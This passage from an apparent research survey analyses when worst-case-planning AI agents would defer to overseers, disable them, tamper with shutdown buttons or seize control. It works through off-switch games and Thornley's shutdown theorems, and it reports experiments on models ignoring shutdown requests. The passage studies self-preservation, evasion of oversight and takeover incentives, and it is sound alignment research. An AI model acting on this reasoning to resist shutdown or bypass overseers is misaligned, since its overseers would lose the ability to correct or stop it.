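Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applies similar reasoning to people and a powerful AI agent. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step while it runs. At each step, people shut it down permanently with probability p. The agent can instead seize control at a one-time cost C, which always works and removes the risk. It discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, so a γ close to 1 means it cares about the distant future. Its incentive to confront people is the value of seizing control at once minus the value of never doing so:

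$$\Delta = \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - C\right) - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the agent seizes control if doing so means giving up less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, the limit is about 3.7 steps' worth.

People then choose whether to trust the agent or shut it down first. Saklakov argues that stable cooperation is possible only if Δ is negative, meaning the agent would lose by seizing control. If Δ is zero or more, people who know this will shut the agent down before it can act. Saklakov notes that even with a negative Δ, the game can settle into mutual attack, and people may strike first if they merely suspect that the agent would gain from a takeover. Checking Δ for a complex agent could be computationally infeasible.

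The model assumes that both sides maximise expected utility and know each other's incentives. Planning for the worst can make the model's condition harder to meet. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent gives up 3 units of reward to seize control, and its best estimate of p is 1%. Cooperation is worth about 9.2 and seizing control is worth 6, so Δ is negative. If the agent can't rule out a p of 10%, cooperation is worth only 5.3 in the worst case, and Δ becomes positive. Uncertainty about whether the takeover would succeed can reverse this again. If the agent would lose all its future reward in a failed attempt, it will cooperate when it can't rule out a failure rate above about 8%. An overseer that plans for the worst may likewise shut down an agent whose Δ is negative, because the overseer can't rule out that Δ is positive.

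Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that Saklakov's model leaves out a third option, in which the agent cooperates while gradually building an industrial base in space. Early conflict would cut the agent off from factories and parts it still needed, which raises C, and its exposure to shutdown would fall as it came to depend less on Earth. Potapov concludes that Δ could be negative in more circumstances than Saklakov's model implies, but offers no calculation and accepts that both sides may be unable to commit to continued cooperation. An agent that slowly moves out of its overseers' reach to prevent them from shutting it down has also still preempted them, even if it avoids a fight.

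## Does uncertainty about what people want make a worst-case agent defer?

An agent that wants to do what people want, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to let them overrule it, because it can learn something about what they want from their decision. This is also enough reason for a worst-case planner to defer if the overseer never makes mistakes. If the overseer might be mistaken or hostile, the planner defers only when it doubts its own judgement enough.

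### An overseer who is always right

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait for the human to decide. Suppose the human knows the action's value to her, U, which may be negative, but the robot doesn't. If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise, so waiting gives the robot the larger of U and 0.

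The main theorem gives the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\}$$

The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off when the action was good, and the second is what it would lose by acting when the action was bad. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

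*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will refuse the hotel if she dislikes it, which is worth 0. There is a 90% chance that she would like it, and it would then be worth 45 on average, so asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

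Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left policies that are robust to a range of human behaviour for future work. But when the human is always right, the theorem extends easily to maximin agents. Waiting gives the robot at least as much as acting and at least as much as switching off, whatever U turns out to be. It therefore has at least as high an expected value under every distribution in the credal set C, and so at least as high a worst case:

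$$\min_{P \in C}\mathbb{E}_P[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big\{\min_{P \in C}\mathbb{E}_P[U],\ 0\big\}$$

Suppose Rob can't rule out a 30% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, and the two averages stay the same. In the worst case, booking is worth 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 5 = 30 and asking is worth 0.7 × 45 = 31.5, so Rob asks.

If Rob can't rule out that Alice is certain to dislike the hotel, asking and doing nothing are both worth 0 in the worst case, and Rob might do nothing. If Rob is certain that she would like it, asking and booking tie, and even the slightest penalty for asking makes Rob book. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain what a person wants never defers, even to someone perfectly rational. Pessimism makes Rob more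 willing to ask despite a penalty. The original Rob would stop asking if the penalty were above 0.5, but the maximin Rob would accept a penalty of up to 1.5.

### An overseer who might give the wrong answer

Real overseers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Neth considers less extreme cases, in which Rob mishears Alice, or Alice lies or deceives herself about what she wants.

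Let e be the probability that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. Asking is then worth

$$0.9(1-e)\times 45 - 0.1e \times 5 = 40.5 - 41e$$

Booking is still worth 40, so Rob stops asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. The limit is low because a wrong refusal loses 45 on average, while a correct one saves only 5, and Rob thinks Alice is nine times as likely to like the hotel as to dislike it. The limit falls as Rob becomes more confident that Alice would like the hotel. If the chance that she would dislike it is only 1%, the limit is about 0.11%.

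Now suppose that Rob's best guess for e is 0.5%, but that it can't rule out anything from 0.2% to 3%. If Rob maximises expected utility using its best guess, it values asking at 40.3, so it asks. If Rob is a maximin agent, it assumes an error rate of 3%, values asking at 39.3, and books the hotel, which is a form of preemption because Alice never gets the chance to refuse.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from merely listening. An expected-utility maximiser that is free to ignore people may value hearing what they think and still not obey them. Suppose Rob is such an agent and knows that the error rate is 2%, and Alice refuses the hotel. There is an 84% chance that she really dislikes it, but booking it is still worth 0.16 × 45 − 0.84 × 5, or about 3, so Rob will book it anyway.

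A maximin agent can also do the opposite, obeying refusals but avoiding questions that might lead to them. Suppose Rob thinks the error rate is between 0.2% and 3%, and Alice refuses the hotel before Rob can book it. If Rob updates each distribution separately, the worst case for booking is now that Alice's answers are very reliable, because then she almost certainly dislikes the hotel. Booking is worth about −4.1 in that case, so Rob obeys. Before Rob asked, however, the worst case was that her answers were unreliable, which gave him a reason not to ask. Testing this agent by giving it orders would show that it obeys them, but not that it may avoid asking.

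The infra-Bayesian update would remove this inconsistency by keeping the agent to its advance plan, but the best advance plan here is to book the hotel whatever Alice says.

Neth argues that such cases undermine the main appeal of the off-switch game. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what people want, and the game seemed to show that they didn't have to, because an uncertain robot would defer anyway. But if people's answers might mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its prior beliefs about what they want, and the right prior may be just as hard to specify. Designers of a maximin agent face the same problem in choosing its credal set.

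### Doubt about its own judgement

The maximin Rob that refused to ask was pessimistic about Alice's answers but not about its own prediction that she had a 90% chance of liking the hotel. Suppose it now doubts both. The chance that she would dislike the hotel could be as high as 30%, and the error rate could still be as high as 3%. In the worst case, booking is worth 30, as before, and asking is worth

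$$0.7 \times 0.97 \times 45 - 0.3 \times 0.03 \times 5 \approx 30.5$$

so Rob asks again, although it trusts Alice no more than it did before.

In general, let d̄ be the highest chance of dislike that Rob considers possible and ē the highest error rate. Both plans do worst when these are at their highest, so Rob asks when

$$45(1-\bar d)(1-\bar e) - 5\,\bar d\,\bar e \;>\; 45(1-\bar d) - 5\,\bar d$$

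which simplifies to

$$\frac{\bar e}{1-\bar e} < \frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{\bar d}{1-\bar d}$$

The odds that Alice answers wrongly must be less than a ninth of the odds that Rob is wrong about the hotel, because the gain from a good hotel is nine times the loss from a bad one.

| Highest chance that Alice dislikes the hotel | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
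| 30% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 10% |

The running example gives a simpler version of this rule. Until now, the agent has been certain that its work is worth 10. Suppose instead that it wants to do what people want, and there is a probability d that its work would be harmful and worth −10. An honest overseer would stop harmful work, leaving 0. A hostile overseer, present with probability p, would stop good work and let harmful work continue. Leaving the overseer alone is then worth 10(1 − p) − 10d. Disabling the overseer still loses 1 and is certain to work, so it is worth 9 − 20d. Using the highest admissible value of each probability, the agent disables the overseer when

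$$\bar p > \bar d + 0.1$$

If the agent has no doubts about its work, the threshold is the original 10%. If it thinks the chance of hostility could be as high as 15%, it disables the overseer only if it is sure that the chance of its work being harmful is below 5%. If it thinks the chance of hostility could be as high as 35%, it still doesn't disable the overseer if it thinks the chance of harm could be as high as 30%.

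The agent's choice therefore depends on whether it is more pessimistic about its overseer or about its own judgement, after allowing for the stakes and the downsides of disabling the overseer. A designer who widens the agent's credal set to make it more cautious could move it toward deferring or toward disabling the overseer.

Too much self-doubt can make the agent useless. If Rob can't rule out a 99.7% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, and the error rate could be 3%, even asking is worth less than 0, so Rob does nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off for expected-utility maximisers. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies gives it a stronger incentive to wait but reduces the value it produces, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

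An agent's self-doubt may also fade as it learns more about what people want. If the error rate could be as high as 3%, Rob stops asking once it can rule out a chance of dislike above about 22%, which it might do by studying Alice's past bookings. In the off-switch game, the robot learns what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

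Uncertainty also doesn't help unless it covers the mistake the agent has actually made. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take an action worth either 2 or −50 to a human, depending on something only she knows. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot believes the action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain, but it considers only favourable possibilities, so it takes the action and ignores an order to shut down. Nothing the human does can then make the game worth playing.

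Planning for the worst case would not protect Carey's robot from its designers' error, because the worst outcome it considers possible is a gain of 2. If its credal set included a sign error, the worst case would be −50, and the robot would choose a safe alternative worth 1. Designers would have to anticipate this kind of error, but they would not need to know whether they had made it.

### Which mistakes matter

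Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot should defer for any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human error. Five quantities are enough: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Acting at once is better than asking when

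$$P(\text{good})\,P(\text{veto}\mid\text{good})\,G \;>\; P(\text{bad})\,P(\text{veto}\mid\text{bad})\,L$$

where G is the average gain and L the average loss. The left side is what the robot expects to lose from wrong vetoes, and the right side is what it expects to save from correct ones. With Neth's numbers, this gives the 1.2% limit again.

The formula includes only vetoes, because approval leads to the same result as acting without asking. If Alice approved every hotel, Rob would lose nothing by asking her. An overseer who is too lenient gives the agent less reason to ask, but the agent has a reason to avoid asking only if the overseer sometimes stops good work.

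Wängberg and colleagues also show that a person who errs with probability e behaves like someone who is perfectly rational with probability 1 − e and otherwise tries to get the worst result. In a single round of this game, Rob therefore treats an overseer who might err the same as one who might be hostile. If Rob can't rule out a 3% chance that an intruder is answering for Alice, it books without asking, just as it does when Alice might err 3% of the time.

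Benavoli and colleagues consider this an unrealistic model of human error, because people don't usually try to minimise their own utility. They assume instead that people perceive the value of each option with some noise, so most mistakes happen when two options are almost equally good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar assumption, with the probability of allowing an action given by

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

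where β measures how error-prone the person is, and e is the base of natural logarithms, not the error rate.

This assumption makes the agent much more willing to ask. If Alice's mistakes followed this formula, Rob would tolerate an overall error rate of almost 8%, because most of her mistakes would concern hotels that she barely liked or disliked. If her mistakes were equally likely at any value, he would tolerate only 1.2%. If Rob knew only the overall error rate and let Murphy choose when she made mistakes, Murphy would make her refuse the hotels she would have liked most, and Rob would stop asking at about 0.6%.

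So even a maximin agent with an accurate upper bound on its overseer's error rate may distrust the overseer too much. To prevent this, designers would also need to give it evidence that the overseer rarely makes serious mistakes.

The way developers collect data can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often train language models by asking people to choose the better of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues show that even a perfectly rational person may choose differently each time if she has to choose between options she can't compare, and so look error-prone to the robot. In their model, a robot that forms only a single best estimate of what she wants will then always avoid her supervision. They also simulated 1,000 robots that each learned from 30 noisy choices, and those with only a single best estimate never deferred.

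### When the agent knows something its overseer doesn't

The original theorem assumes the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid oversight even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In the main example, an AI assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has a different value in each.

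| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The overall average is then 1. The assistant can raise it to 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code.

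With legacy code, the human always gives the wrong answer. She rejects the code on version 1.0, where it would gain 3, and approves it on version 2.0, where it would lose 1. To the assistant, a rational overseer who lacks one fact behaves just like the hostile overseer in Wängberg and colleagues' model.

Planning for the worst case doesn't make the assistant ask about legacy code. If it has no probabilities for the two versions and the human decides as before, running the code and asking are both worth −1 in the worst case, so the assistant switches itself off. If it knows the chance of version 2.0 is at most 75%, it runs the code without asking. Doubt about the computer can make the assistant more cautious, but not more deferential, because the human's answer wouldn't usefully resolve that doubt.

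Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. In the example, telling her the type of code would raise the average to 2. But partial improvements, such as giving the human more information or letting the assistant send her more messages but not tell her everything, can make the assistant ask less often.

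In one example, the operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. One type of code is worth +1, −2 and +3 on these versions respectively, so running it without asking is worth 2/3 on average. If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she approves only on 2.0. Asking about this code is then worth 1 on average, so the assistant asks. If she sees the full version, she also approves on 1.1, because another type of code works well there. Seeing the full version improves her decisions overall but makes them worse for the first type of code. Asking about that type is now worth only 1/3 on average, so the assistant runs it without asking.

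An assistant that avoids oversight in these games still gets the best result for the human, as measured by their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues see reason to worry anyway, because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. An assistant that bypasses the human to maximise that function may also bypass the only check on what the function leaves out.

Sometimes an agent avoids asking because it expects the overseer to be too trusting. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the grasp is hazardous. A safe grasp is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so she values the grasp at 49 on average and would allow it. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. But asking lowers the payoff by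 100, and if the operator sticks to her original estimate, she will approve the grasp anyway. Tong's robot can only ask or go ahead, so it goes ahead and the shelf collapses.

The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then stops the grasp whenever the robot asks, and the loss is 100 instead of 840.

A pessimistic operator could also prevent the accident without any such understanding. She would stop the grasp if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. If she couldn't rule out a 40% chance, she would value the grasp at −78 in the worst case and stop it when asked, so the robot would have a reason to ask. Pessimism in the robot can have the opposite effect. If it can't rule out that the chance of her stopping the grasp is below 12%, asking isn't worthwhile in the worst case, and it goes ahead without asking her.

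## Do the theorems about shutdown apply to worst-case planners?

The best-known theorems about shutdown apply to most worst-case planners, but not all. They assume that an agent attaches a single probability distribution to each action, while a worst-case planner attaches a set of distributions. A worst-case planner that would rather keep running than shut down may therefore still want its shutdown button to work some of the time. It loses this motive if it works out the worst case again at every step, or if shutting down is never the better outcome.

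### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent expects a press with probability g if it leaves the button alone, a lower probability f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher probability h if it tries to cause one. These actions use up no resources and affect only the chance of a press, not what happens afterwards.

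The First Theorem concerns what the agent does. If it prefers running to shutting down, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof needs six conditions, most of them about lotteries, which are probability distributions over possible futures:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
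2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step, and uses the prediction to work out what each action leads to now.
4. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
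5. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

The fourth and fifth conditions imply that the agent's earlier action doesn't affect how much it values shutting down or running. The three actions then differ only in the chance of the button being pressed. If the agent prefers running, Better Chances implies that it picks the action with the lowest chance of a press.

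The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It adds a condition, Completeness, that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A small improvement to either lottery ends exact indifference. In Thornley's example, an agent can have a short or a long run and can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about how long it runs.

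The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up in order to tamper. To be useful, an agent must be patient enough to sometimes accept less now to get more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Then it would give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second, if it could then discover 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

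Thornley uses the theorems as a guide to design, since an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must break at least one of their conditions. Thornley proposes breaking Completeness.

### Which conditions does a maximin agent meet?

Thornley doesn't discuss maximin agents, and the theorems as stated don't cover them, because a maximin agent associates each action with a set of lotteries rather than a single one. A natural extension applies the conditions to plans, with each plan valued at its worst case.

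The theorems apply in full if the agent's credal set contains only one distribution, so maximin can make a difference only when the agent is unsure of the probabilities. A related result by Nayebi also applies in full in that case, because it covers agents that have a single prior and maximise expected reward. Nayebi shows that no single reward function can make such an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment where it can switch itself off, rewire itself or cause a catastrophe.

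A maximin agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness because it gives each plan a number that doesn't depend on the alternatives. The Second Theorem therefore applies to it. The theorem wouldn't apply to some other cautious rules. Minimax regret violates Option Set Independence, since regret depends on what else the agent could have done, and the permissive rule that Bradley and Steele recommend violates Completeness.

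The Third Theorem compares futures that contain no uncertainty, so it also applies to maximin agents. When shutdown is possible but not certain, how much a maximin agent will give up to avoid it depends on the upper probability of shutdown. With 101 facts at stake and an upper probability of 15%, the fact-finding agent would give up to 15 facts, while an expected-utility maximiser that estimates the probability at 5% would give up at most 5.

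Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is a condition on the agent's goals, so a maximin agent might or might not meet it. Designers could try to make the agent violate it by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley gives two reasons not to rely on this. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering that came up in training, and still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

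Planning for the worst case makes the second problem harder. If tampering is certain to work, an agent that can't rule out a 100% chance of a hostile intervention will tamper unless its dislike of tampering outweighs everything at stake.

Of the three remaining conditions, Better Chances and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries can both fail for a maximin agent, and Backward Induction has two versions.

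### Wanting the button to work half the time

Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two states the world is in and has no probabilities for them. In state 1, its work is going well, so continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3. In state 2, a fault is spoiling the work, so continuing is worth 4 and shutting down is worth 9. The worst case is 4 for continuing and 3 for shutting down, so an agent that plans for the worst case prefers to continue.

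| Chance of shutdown | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Better Chances would require the agent to prefer a 0% chance of shutdown to a 50% chance, but the agent prefers the 50% chance because it gives an expected value of 6.5 in either state. This hedges in the same way as tossing a coin to choose a colour in Ellsberg's urn bet. An expected-utility maximiser that thought the two states equally likely would value running on at 7 and shutting down at 6, so it would want the lowest possible chance of shutdown.

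Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries fails for the same reason. If shutting down were worth 4 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, the agent would be indifferent between running on and shutting down, but an even chance of each would guarantee it an expected value of 7. This failure doesn't affect Thornley's proof, which uses the condition only to swap futures that are identical except for the agent's tampering. In each state, those futures are worth the same as each other, so a maximin agent is also indifferent between them. The proof breaks only because Better Chances fails.

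An agent of this kind still isn't safe. It wants a 50% chance of shutdown, and will tamper with the button to get it. It has reason to provoke more presses if its overseer would press the button 20% of the time, even though it prefers to keep running, and to make the button less reliable if the overseer would press it 80% of the time. But if the agent could only tamper by disabling the button completely, it would do so only if the chance of a press was above about 86%.

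The agent also doesn't need the overseer's button to hedge. If it can switch itself off, it can disable the button, toss its own coin and get the same 6.5.

The hedge works only if presses are independent of the state. An honest and well-informed overseer would press the button only in state 2, which is better for the agent than a coin because leaving the button alone would then guarantee 9. A hostile overseer would press it only in state 1, and leaving the button alone would then guarantee only 3. Suppose the agent knows that its overseer presses the button half the time, but not when. In the worst case, the two states are equally likely and the overseer presses only in state 1, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. Disabling it is worth 4, so the agent disables it.

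### Looking for the worst case at every step

The agent in the table evaluates a whole plan at once, so Murphy has to pick one state for all of it. Many planners instead work backwards one step at a time, finding the worst case after each possible event and then averaging the results. The usual methods for solving robust Markov decision processes do this, because they let Murphy choose separately in every situation.

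If the agent works this way, it first values running on at 4 and shutting down at 3, then weighs those values by their chances. A 50% chance of shutdown is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, not 6.5. In effect, Murphy picks state 2 if nobody presses the button and state 1 if somebody does, even though the state was settled beforehand. If the chance of a press is g, leaving the button alone is worth 4 − g. Lowering g raises the value, so Better Chances holds again and the agent prevents the press.

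This is the second version of Backward Induction. Both kinds of agent can predict their own behaviour correctly, but they combine the predictions differently. An agent that finds the worst case in each branch separately and then combines those worst cases behaves as the First Theorem predicts.

An agent that evaluates whole plans can also lose the hedge later. Suppose it leaves the button alone, expecting a 50% chance of a press, and then sees the overseer reach for the button. If it updates each distribution separately and recalculates the worst case, continuing to run is worth 4 and shutting down is worth 3, so it blocks the press. The infra-Bayesian update would keep the agent to its original plan.

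An agent that foresees its change of mind knows that it will keep running whatever happens, so its plan is worth only 4. It would gain 2.5 if somebody made the button impossible to block, and might even help to strengthen the button against itself. If the button could still be blocked, the agent would block the press when the time came.

### When only the chance of a press is uncertain

In the hedging example, the agent is unsure what running on and shutting down are worth. Suppose instead that it knows how much more running on is worth than shutting down, but doesn't know the chance of a press. The worst case is then the highest admissible chance of a press, as in the earlier threshold calculation, so the agent picks the action that makes that highest chance as low as possible.

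If tampering is free, as the First Theorem assumes, and changes the range from 1–15% to 0–5%, the agent tampers.

Conversely, if the agent values shutting down more than continuing to run, its worst case is the lowest admissible chance that the button will be pressed, and it tries to raise that chance. So the First Theorem's conclusion holds again whenever tampering shifts the chance in the expected direction under every admissible distribution.

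As before, the agent may hold back if tampering might backfire. Thornley's setting rules out backfiring, because the agent there always believes that trying to prevent a press of the shutdown button makes one less likely.

The conclusion still holds if the agent doesn't know the exact values of running on and shutting down, as long as running on is better in every state it admits. A lower chance of a press then improves every case, including the worst. A maximin agent can hedge with its shutdown button only if it admits a state in which shutting down would be better. The original example has no such state, since a hostile intervention is never better than uninterrupted work. An agent that doubts the value of its own work, like those that defer to people because they are unsure what people want, may well admit such a state.

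### Bets on shutdown

Another impossibility result concerns agents that are supposed to be indifferent to whether they shut down. Audere (2023), in the online post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, defines two conditions that designers might want. The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected utility when two actions make shutdown equally likely. The weak indifference condition requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it has a higher expected utility both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't. An agent that violates weak indifference is willing to give up some utility to change the chance of shutdown.

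Audere proved that no agent can always meet both conditions without circular preferences. The example in the proof involves bets on a war between two countries, but a reader suggested a version about an AI agent. The agent can behave in a way that looks dangerous, which will probably lead people to shut it down, or in a way that looks safe. It can also choose between long projects, which have value only if it keeps running, and short tasks, which have value only if it doesn't. It loses 0.1 if it chooses the work that suits the more likely outcome.

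| Action | Value if it keeps running | Value if it shuts down | Chance that it keeps running | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: look dangerous, long projects | 1.0 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| B: look dangerous, short tasks | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| C: look safe, short tasks | 0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| D: look safe, long projects | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer B to A, because both make shutdown equally likely and B has the higher expected value. Weak indifference requires it to prefer C to B, because C is better by 0.1 whether or not the agent shuts down. By the same reasoning, it must prefer D to C and A to D, so its preferences form a cycle.

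A maximin agent can't have circular preferences, because it gives every action a number. When the probabilities are known, as in the table, it acts like an expected-utility maximiser and violates weak indifference. A would be better than D by 0.1 in either event, but the agent prefers D because D makes the good event more likely.

The result changes if the agent is unsure of the probabilities. Suppose it knows only that the less likely event in each row has a chance between 10% and 85%. In the worst case, A and C are worth 0.1 while B and D are worth 0.05, so the agent prefers A and C, as weak indifference requires. But if the true chance is 10%, it earns 0.1 on average when it could have earned 0.8. At that probability, its choice violates the sane pure bets condition. One could weaken the condition to apply only when one action is better under every admissible distribution. A maximin agent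 would always meet this weaker version, but the weaker version doesn't apply here, because neither A nor B is better across the whole range.

If the agent can randomise, it does better by tossing a coin between A and B, which guarantees 0.45 whether or not it shuts down. The agent then gains nothing by changing the chance of shutdown, so planning for the worst case here produces the indifference that designers wanted. But once the agent could rule out a chance above 45% for the less likely event, B and D would guarantee more than the coin toss, and the agent would again care which event occurred.

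Audere points out that indifferent agents can go wrong in the opposite way. One agent described in *Corrigibility* would bet at any odds that its button will stay unpressed. It might risk losing a million paperclips to gain one, even if a press was likely. A maximin agent would refuse that bet if it could not rule out that a press was likely, but it may also refuse bets that are good on any reasonable estimate.

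### Do the theorems support fears of a catastrophe?

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Thornley's First Theorem but doubts that it supports fears of an existential catastrophe. To support them, the theorem would have to show that agents resist shutdown when their own actions are about to cause a catastrophe and people have asked them to stop. But it describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

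A request to shut down could lead many agents to expect to do better by shutting down, because it is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. It could also give an agent that cares about people's wishes a reason not to tamper with the button, and such an agent would no longer meet Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thorstad therefore argues that a catastrophic conclusion requires showing that agents will be badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it. Showing that it is difficult to build an agent that always does what people want is not enough.

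Benavoli and colleagues make a similar point mathematically. They re-prove Thornley's results by assuming that a person's preferences about the shutdown instruction are independent of their preferences about the task. The results no longer follow if shutting down is better after the person says "shut down" and worse after they say "don't shut down". They add that an agent would find this pattern hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

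Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about the goals that agents acquire in training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, swapping two rewards gives another function that favours carrying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future. If there are many ways to carry on, most functions favour one of them over shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained models do generalise to unfamiliar situations, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This dispute is about which goals an agent learns, so whether the agent plans for the worst case makes little difference.

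Pessimism can strengthen Thorstad's main objection. In the earlier model, where harmful work was worth −10, an agent whose upper probability of hostility was 15% left its overseer alone if the chance that its work was harmful could be as high as 5%. If harmful work is instead a catastrophe worth −1,000, that chance only has to reach about 0.06%. So a maximin agent that cares about catastrophes, and thinks there is even a slight chance it will cause one, has a strong reason to keep an overseer who is probably honest.

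Nobody appears to have published a reply to Thorstad. The best available reply is that an agent can disable its overseers before they make any request. It then has no request to obey or learn from, so it will hold back only if it expects their future requests to be useful. Even an agent that cares about people might not expect this. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes one reason, which is that the agent may do better by learning what it needs to know from observing them. Garber and colleagues showed another, which is that it may have information they lack. A worst-case planner may also be unable to rule out that the next request will come from someone hostile.

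This reply shows that agents don't have to be confused or uncaring to avoid oversight, but it doesn't show that they would then cause a catastrophe. Thorstad's demand for further assumptions therefore still applies to the most extreme risks, though it has less force against the narrower claim that a worst-case planner may disable its overseers.

Thorstad considers shutdown tests on current models weak evidence that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Those models are also not known to be worst-case planners. Newer tests do show how much depends on whether a model can tell who is giving the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) added a shutdown request to recordings of partly finished programming work and observed how seven models responded. The models could confirm by digital signature that the request came from a trusted operator. Over 63,000 trials, they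 failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on where the tasks came from.

When the models had no trusted operator or signature to check, the failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, while Qwen stopped for none. Some models that readily obeyed real orders were therefore also easy for an impostor to stop. Proof of who is giving an order could likewise lower a worst-case planner's upper probability of hostility, but it wouldn't help if the agent suspected the trusted operator. Some of the tested models also kept working after confirming that a request was genuine.

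## Which corrigibility proposals still work when the agent plans for the worst?

A corrigibility proposal still works under worst-case planning if it gives the agent a reason not to interfere with shutdown, and that reason holds regardless of the probabilities. Proposals that balance the value of continuing to run against the value of shutting down tend to fail, because a maximin agent may use the lowest value in the range for one and the highest for the other. Most of the proposals that work protect only the off switch, so the agent may still block other kinds of correction.

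None of the papers behind these proposals analyses a maximin agent. The maximin results below are illustrative calculations, and the other results come from the papers.

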